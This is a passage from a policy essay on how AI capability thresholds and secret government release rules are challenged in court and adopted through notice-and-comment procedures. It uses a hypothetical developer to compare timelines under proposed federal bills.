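Section 4821 is less of an obstacle here than in Anthropic's case. Congress exempted export-control functions from section 551 and sections 553 to 559, but not from section 552. On a literal reading, a secret export rule that applied to every developer would still have to appear in the Federal Register. Section 552 wouldn't have helped Anthropic, because the June directive was addressed only to that company, which received it.

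The order contains no fines, but if the government ever fined a developer for crossing the classified threshold, the developer would have a separate constitutional defence. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court set aside findings against two television networks because the regulator had not given them fair notice that brief swearing and nudity could break its rules. A developer that cannot know what the threshold is would have an even stronger claim than the networks did.

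### The suit for the documents

Protect Democracy has avoided most of these difficulties by asking for the text instead of challenging it. Anyone can request records under the Freedom of Information Act, so to sue, the group needs no injury beyond the refusal. It asked four agencies for the framework in August and sued on 1 September. It is not seeking the classified benchmarks or thresholds. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) also lists a request for a preliminary injunction to speed up the process.

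Bot Mutiny reports that the government withheld the framework under three exemptions, which cover classified information, information protected by another statute, and privileged internal documents. The privilege claim looks weak because officials have finished the framework and explained it to companies. In *NLRB v. Sears* (1975), the Supreme Court explained that agencies can protect the discussion leading to a policy but must disclose the policy they adopt.

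The exemption for classified information is the government's best defence, but it is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August. The official may have spoken loosely, or some pages may mention classified thresholds. The government also claims that it cannot separate out any part fit for release, which is surprising because it showed the document to companies. Judges still defer heavily to sworn explanations about classification, so Protect Democracy could easily lose on this point.

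Even a victory might not put the framework in the Federal Register. The D.C. Circuit held in *Kennecott Utah Copper v. Department of the Interior* (1996) that a court can order an agency to give records to the person who requested them, but cannot use the Act to order the agency to publish them in the Federal Register. This would matter little, because Protect Democracy would post the text.

### Pressure on OpenAI

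OpenAI received no directive over GPT-5.6, so a challenge to its limited launch would have to concern informal pressure. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission sent a book distributor lists of titles it considered unsuitable for young people. The commission could not punish anyone, but it mentioned that it could recommend prosecutions, and a police officer visited to ask what the distributor had done. The distributor stopped selling the books. The Supreme Court held that the commission's conduct was unconstitutional censorship, even though the distributor was legally free to ignore the lists.

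In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the same principle to a financial regulator. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, who supervised insurers in New York, had privately offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously let the claim proceed. It considered Vullo's power over the insurers, the wording of her communications, whether the insurers took them as threats, and whether she had mentioned consequences for refusing.

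Some of these points would favour OpenAI. The government had obvious power over it and had used that power against its main competitor two weeks earlier. The wording would not favour OpenAI, because the public record contains a request and no threat. OpenAI may have agreed out of fear, but it may also have thought a staged launch sensible or wanted a good relationship with a large customer. A court would want to see the messages between the company and the officials.

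The bigger problem is that both cases protect speech, and nothing public suggests that officials delayed GPT-5.6 because they disliked its answers. If an agency held up a model until the developer changed what it told users about the President, *Vullo* would apply quite directly, and the Center for American Progress worries about this kind of demand. A delay for security testing is closer to a restriction on selling a dangerous product, and the Constitution gives companies much less protection against such restrictions.

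A customer who had to wait for GPT-5.6 would be in an even weaker position. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a suit by social media users who blamed federal pressure for the removal of their posts, partly because the platforms had their own reasons to remove them. The customer could at least cite OpenAI's statement that it limited the launch at the government's request. But the wait ended in July, and the customer would have to show that another was likely.

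That leaves OpenAI as the natural plaintiff, but it has little reason to sue. It got its approval after 12 days, and the officials it would be suing also review the new models it will want to launch.

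## Which adoption, notice and comment procedures should apply

People who complain that a capability threshold lacks a proper procedure may be asking for adoption, notice or comment. Adoption means that an identified body approves a dated text. Notice means that the people affected can read the text before it applies. Comment means that outsiders can object to a proposed text and get reasons for the final choice.

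A threshold can meet one of the requirements of adoption, notice and comment without meeting the others. Anthropic's board approves each version of the company's policy, which counts as adoption, but the company may give almost no notice because it can publish the new text as late as the day it takes effect. The White House let three companies give feedback on a draft of its framework for covered frontier models, but the public still can't read the final version. The European code's drafters received hundreds of comments but did not have to answer them.

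### What different thresholds require

No law requires adoption, notice or comment procedures for a threshold that a company writes for itself and nobody enforces. A formal adoption procedure is still worthwhile, because it takes almost no effort and prevents disputes about which text applied on the day of a release. Notice matters when customers plan around a threshold. For example, a bank that chose a hypothetical company, Larkfield, for its classifiers needs to know in advance if Larkfield is about to drop them. A comment procedure is harder to demand, since a company can normally decide what it sells without consulting anyone, and critics can publish their objections without one.

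Once a statute penalises Larkfield for breaking its own threshold, the threshold's wording determines when the state can act, so the state has good reason to control how Larkfield changes it. SB 53 lets a developer publish a material change up to 30 days after making it, so it doesn't guarantee advance notice. A legislature could require Larkfield to publish a looser threshold before it takes effect. The people the threshold protects, such as the patients of a hospital that attackers might target, have a claim to comment on changes, but Larkfield doesn't need a chance to comment on its own text.

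A threshold that applies to all developers needs adoption, notice and comment procedures, because Larkfield's rivals did not write it and cannot avoid it by changing their own frameworks. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a federal agency would ordinarily have to give them notice and a chance to comment. Companies that agreed on a common threshold would not have to do either for outsiders.

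Full notice of a classified threshold is impossible. An official can still sign and date the threshold, and the public can comment on the parts that need no secrecy, such as how a developer contests a result. Review by outside experts with security clearances is the closest substitute for public comment on the secret tests.

### Who bears the risk and who would comment

One argument for a comment period is that raising a threshold can put people at risk who gain nothing from the change. If Larkfield raises its High level from 60% to 80% on its hacking test, it no longer needs classifiers to release a model that scores 70%, so it can earn money sooner. A hospital that buys nothing from Larkfield gets none of that money but may face attackers with a better tool, and it can't protect itself by choosing another supplier. In a comment period, its managers could explain that their equipment takes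 four months to update and that they need the classifiers until then.

In practice, a hospital might never comment on a proposed rule, because few hospitals employ anyone who can assess a test of hacking ability. Large developers employ many such people and have a great deal at stake. They could fill the record with detailed submissions and press for a rule that suits their own models but burdens smaller rivals. Critics call this capture, because the regulator ends up serving the companies it regulates.

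But large developers have private access to officials even without a comment period, as they did with the White House framework. A public record would at least show what each company had asked for. An agency can also reduce developers' advantage by asking hospitals and power companies directly, in plain language, how a change would affect them. If it relies on readers of the Federal Register, it will hear mostly from developers.

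### What outsiders know

Outsiders may also know things that a threshold's drafters have missed. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to cross common limits until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree* reports that he would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token in a text. Perplexity is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. If a model gave two of these tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the mean is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4. A lower score indicates better predictions.

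A statistician might object that the score depends on the chosen text and on how each model divides it into tokens, so two companies' figures may not be comparable. A security researcher might add that later training can make a model better at hacking without improving its perplexity. OpenAI's scientists presumably know this, and Pachocki also proposed using other measurements. But an open consultation would require somebody to answer these objections before the limits applied to anyone.

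According to the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI's risk assessments already draw on feedback from academics, independent experts, industry bodies and governments "where appropriate", and OpenAI decides when that is. People it does not consult can respond only after publication. In 2025, the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* expressed moderate worry about the published thresholds, especially in cybersecurity, and described cybersecurity as the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment. Ten months later, OpenAI and the Midas Project were disputing when a High finding in cybersecurity triggered those safeguards. Comments on a draft might have exposed the ambiguity before OpenAI had a model to release.

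People need technical detail to comment usefully, but some of that detail could help attackers or spoil the tests, as with the government's classified benchmark. A developer can avoid most of this danger by publishing the kind of ability it tests, the pass mark and the reasons for that mark, while keeping the questions private. Outsiders could then argue about whether a 60% pass mark is too high, but the developer would need independent specialists to check in confidence whether the questions are realistic and publish their conclusions.

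### Reasons, delay and fewer promises

A duty to give reasons would make some changes harder. Larkfield would find it hard to justify raising its High level on the ground that its next model exceeded the old level. If it had to answer the hospital's objection, it would need evidence that a model scoring 70% did not pose the danger the company had described when it chose 60%. Larkfield might still invent a respectable reason, but its employees, auditors and customers could compare that reason with the one it gave for the next change.

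The usual objection to such procedures is delay. The FRONTIER Act, a federal AI safety bill, appeared in July 2026. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes private verification of AI, praised the bill for not writing one testing method into law. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, warned against "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place". Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, likewise praised the bill for licensing private verifiers instead of putting detailed technical standards into law.

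These are good arguments against detailed statutes, but they count less against requiring comment on a threshold that a developer or agency can later amend. Delay also does more harm when a developer wants to tighten a threshold than when it wants to loosen one. If Larkfield has to wait to tighten a threshold, the public remains exposed to a danger the company has already recognised. A delay in loosening one keeps existing safeguards in place for a few more weeks, which may inconvenience customers and block some legitimate security work. It therefore makes sense to let developers tighten a threshold immediately and take comments later, but to require comment before they loosen one.

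This rule could make developers reluctant to tighten a threshold, because they couldn't easily loosen it again. Allowing temporary tightenings that end on a stated date, perhaps after 90 days, would partly solve this, since the developer could then return to the old level without a consultation. Someone would also have to decide which changes count as loosening, because a developer can make a threshold more lenient by replacing a hard test with an easier one. An independent auditor would be better placed to judge this than the developer.

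A comment requirement, like liability for broken promises, might also lead companies to promise less or to move their thresholds into internal documents. This is a strong reason not to require comment on purely voluntary thresholds. The reason is weaker when a statute already requires a company to publish its thresholds, although the company could still publish the bare minimum. A legislature that requires comment should therefore also specify what a framework must contain.

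### The available procedures

Publishing a change after it takes effect is the quickest procedure, and it creates a record that auditors and courts can use. But nobody outside the company can point out a mistake before the change takes effect.

A developer could instead run its own comment period. It would publish the old and new wording side by side, accept objections for a fixed time, and answer the significant ones when it adopted the final text. Any company could do this now. The main weakness is that the company would judge objections to its own draft, and nobody could overrule a poor answer. If an auditor collected and published the comments, the company could not hide embarrassing ones.

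Consensus standard-setting goes further by giving some outsiders a vote. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits American standards bodies, requires them to allow at least 30 days of public review, even for a short text. Votes and appeals add more time. International standards often take about three years. A standard developed this way would deserve more trust than a text Larkfield wrote alone, but new models might make it obsolete before anyone could use it.

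Agencies can take a middle course by inviting comments on guidance. Since 2000, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has followed a regulation on "good guidance practices", 21 CFR 10.115. For Level 1 guidance, which covers first interpretations of a law, major policy changes, complex scientific issues and highly controversial subjects, the FDA publishes a draft, invites comments and considers them before issuing a final version. For Level 2 guidance, which covers minor changes and descriptions of existing practice, it can publish the final text immediately and take comments afterwards.

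The distinction would suit capability thresholds well. Raising the High level from 60% to 80% would need a draft, but replacing leaked test questions with equally hard ones would not. An AI regulator could also copy two safeguards from the FDA's regulation: staff may depart from guidance only with good reason and a supervisor's agreement, and the agency may not first announce new expectations to the general public in a speech or press release. However, the FDA doesn't have to answer each significant comment on guidance, and a company may use another method that satisfies the law, so a threshold adopted this way would not bind all developers.

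The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, has supported public comment on guidance for decades, though agencies can ignore its recommendations. In 1976 it recommended that agencies normally use notice and comment for guidance likely to have a substantial impact on the public, even though the law doesn't require it. In 1995 it recommended that agencies take comments after issuing rules that were too urgent to propose first.

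Full rulemaking would give the threshold the force of law. The Administrative Procedure Act sets no minimum length for the comment period, but under a 1993 executive order, agencies should usually allow at least 60 days. The White House can also review a significant rule for up to 90 days before the agency proposes it and up to another 90 before the agency adopts it.

In an emergency, a federal agency can adopt a rule immediately and take comments later. Federal law sets no general expiry date for such rules, so an agency may have little reason to complete the ordinary procedure. In California, by contrast, an emergency regulation normally lapses after 180 days unless the agency renews it or completes that procedure, and a Florida emergency rule normally lasts no more than 90 days. A federal AI regulator should have a similar limit, because otherwise it could use one emergency to avoid public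 comment indefinitely.

### Three weeks before launch

On Monday 1 March 2027, Larkfield learns that its new model scores 70% on the hacking test. The High level is 60%, the classifiers aren't ready, and the company plans to launch the model on 22 March. It wants to raise the High level to 80% so that the model no longer needs classifiers.

The table shows how soon the looser level could apply. In the first three rows, Larkfield is changing its own framework. In the others, the 60% figure is in a common standard, an agency's guidance or a regulation, so Larkfield would have to persuade someone else to change it. The rows for guidance and full rulemaking assume 60 days for comments and 30 days to consider them, which would be very fast for a contested rule.

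| Procedure | Minimum time | Earliest date for the 80% level | Days after planned launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication after the change | None | 1 March | 0 |
| Short company comment period | 14 days for comments, 4 to answer | 19 March | 0 |
| Longer company comment period | 30 days for comments, 7 to answer | 7 April | 16 |
| Consensus standard | 30 days for review, then votes and appeals | After 31 March, probably years later | At least 10 |
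| Guidance with comment | 60 days for comments, 30 to consider them | 30 May | 69 |
| Full rulemaking | 60 days for comments, 30 to consider them | 30 May | 69 |
| Emergency adoption | None, if an emergency exists | 1 March | 0 |

The two 30 May dates match only on paper, because an agency usually needs much longer to write a rule that will survive in court. They match because the Administrative Procedure Act waives the normal 30-day wait for a rule that relieves a restriction. A rule that tightened the level on the same schedule would ordinarily take effect on 29 June. Emergency adoption would be quick but probably unlawful, since the only urgency comes from a launch date that Larkfield chose. Publishing after the change would cause no delay, and Larkfield could wait until 31 March, nine days after the launch, to explain the change.

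Epoch AI, a research organisation, ranks models on an index of their general capabilities. Models that reach first place have held it for a median of roughly seven weeks. If Larkfield's model took the lead at its launch on 22 March, a typical lead would end around 10 May. A delay of 16 days would use up about a third of that period, and a delay until 30 May all of it, so a developer would understandably object to guidance or full rulemaking.

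But these procedures need not delay the model, even though they delay the looser threshold. Larkfield can still launch on 22 March if it finishes the classifiers by then, or a little later if they take longer. It loses seven weeks in first place only if it chooses to wait for permission to omit the classifiers instead of building them. Developers already accept delays for other safety work. In November, OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements, including safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough), slow its releases.

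Thresholds also last much longer than leading models. OpenAI announced its current definition of Critical on 15 April 2025 and applied it to Astra on 1 September 2026, 72 weeks later. That is about ten times as long as the median leading model stays in first place. OpenAI was rewriting the framework by August and had not replaced the definition by late October, so it had time to take comments on a draft for 60 days. A developer can consult the public during its yearly review without delaying any launch.

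A developer that waits for its test results before proposing a looser threshold will usually be too late to change it before launch. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after it found that it could not rule out Critical ability, so a 37-day comment procedure starting with that finding would have ended after the launch. The delay is an advantage, because Larkfield would have to propose a change before it knew which model would benefit. Thirty days of comment and a written answer seem reasonable for loosening a threshold that a statute enforces against the company that wrote it. Two weeks would let Larkfield adjust the threshold to fit a finished model, while 90 days would add little for a text that binds only one company.

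### Bills in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on 4 June 2026. The draft would require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow safety frameworks. Licensed private auditors would check whether developers complied and whether the frameworks were adequate. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office describes no public comment on a company's thresholds. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, would write only voluntary standards.

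The sponsors invited comments on the draft, as Hendrix (2026) records in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. Unions and consumer groups quickly criticised its plan to override state laws on AI development for three years. The sponsors later split the package into separate bills for different committees, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, and introduced the safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July.

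The FRONTIER Act appeared 49 days after the draft, and Fathom credits the sponsors with adopting substantive improvements from critics. The Act lets the government set minimum requirements for frameworks by regulation, a power that Trahan's summary of the June draft does not mention. This suggests that public comment can improve even a very long text within the length of a typical lead on Epoch's index. The comparison is imperfect because the sponsors did not have to answer objections and Fathom supports the bill.

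The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require notice and comment for government rules, but not for a company's own changes. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue the minimum requirements, then review them at least once a year. If the Under Secretary allowed 60 days for comments, only 120 would remain to draft the proposal and answer objections. The rules would have to cover how developers identify "risk thresholds utilized by such developer", which probably lets each company choose the level. A rule that set the High level at 60% for every developer would risk a lawsuit over the Under Secretary's authority.

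If Larkfield had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and earned more than $50 million over the previous three years, it would count as a large developer. It could then raise its High level on 1 March and publish a justification by 31 March, as under SB 53. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, but each day counts as a separate violation, so publishing the justification 20 days late could lead to penalties of up to $20 million.

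Developers above higher limits of $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue would also need a licensed verifier to assess whether their frameworks were adequate and report at least every six months. The verifier could object to Larkfield's 80% level even though the public had no formal chance to. The verifier would work from its own plan of tests and methods, which the Under Secretary would approve when granting the licence, possibly with advice from expert panels. The bill's comment requirement covers regulations, and a single licence isn't a regulation. The public might therefore comment on general requirements for verifiers but never see a proposal for the tests used to decide whether a threshold is strict enough.

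Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order restricting a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for lifting it, and the developer could seek a quick hearing and then go to court. These safeguards are sensible substitutes for public comment when the danger concerns one model and requires immediate action.

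The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers about catastrophic-risk transparency, audits or incident reports, so California probably could not add a comment period to SB 53. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may proceed without Obernolte. The new version would reportedly override only less strict state laws, which might leave room for a state comment requirement. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

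*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposed that a federal regulator, rather than developers, set minimum safety standards. The regulator would do so on a fixed cycle, drawing on companies' commitments, CAISI's analysis and independent research. Developers would have to express their thresholds in terms of model behaviour or test results, and the regulator would publish every framework in a public catalogue. The regulator could relax a technical standard after advances in safety science, but could not lower the public's margin of safety. Larkfield could therefore move to 80% only if the federal minimum allowed it. If the minimum were 60%, Larkfield would have to persuade the regulator to change it by showing that 80% was now equally safe.

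ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that developers should inform the rules, but that companies that might benefit from weak oversight should not write them. ARI provides for adoption and notice but does not mention public comment. If its regulator issued binding standards, the Administrative Procedure Act would normally require a public-comment step. Congress should state this requirement expressly, because otherwise the "inputs" ARI describes could come mostly from large companies and experts the regulator already knows. ARI's emergency orders would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them.

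OpenAI and Anthropic have proposed less government control. Zvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* reports that OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would have CAISI evaluate the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but not approve or block releases. If CAISI recommended a threshold for all developers under that system, the FDA's procedure for Level 1 guidance would fit well. Developers would need a reason to follow the recommendation, though, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the blueprint relies on liability for severe harms but doesn't turn that principle into a workable standard.

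According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), Anthropic's draft bill would have developers publish safety plans, and only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request. A court hearing would protect the developer well, but it would come too late for outsiders who thought the safety plan was too weak.

### Public criteria with classified tests

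Any of these systems might need secret tests, especially for hacking ability. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) proposes public criteria with classified tests, on the model of export controls. For decades, the government has published technical limits for exports, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods secret. A software company could check the limit to see whether its product needed a licence. For AI, the government would publish the kinds of ability that lead to a review, along with a simple screen based on computing power or capability.

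De Mooy would also set a time limit on reviews, after which release would be the default. The government would have to choose from a fixed list of outcomes, give written reasons and allow an appeal to another authority. This default is risky if officials are slow, but she would let them continue a restriction under a defined legal power if they stated its basis.

The comparison with encryption is imperfect because a company chooses the length of a key but has to discover how well its model can hack. A public description such as "advanced cyber ability" would not let Larkfield predict the result of a secret test. The government could reduce this uncertainty by publishing sample tasks of similar difficulty, or by letting developers run the test early in training. Outsiders could comment on the sample tasks without ever seeing the real ones.

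Under the current executive order, the director of the National Security Agency appears to both set and apply the standard. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, independently assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Although the assessors depend on the Defense Department for their contracts, they could catch technical errors in a test that the public can't see. A hospital refused early access could also compare its case with the published criteria and ask why it was refused.
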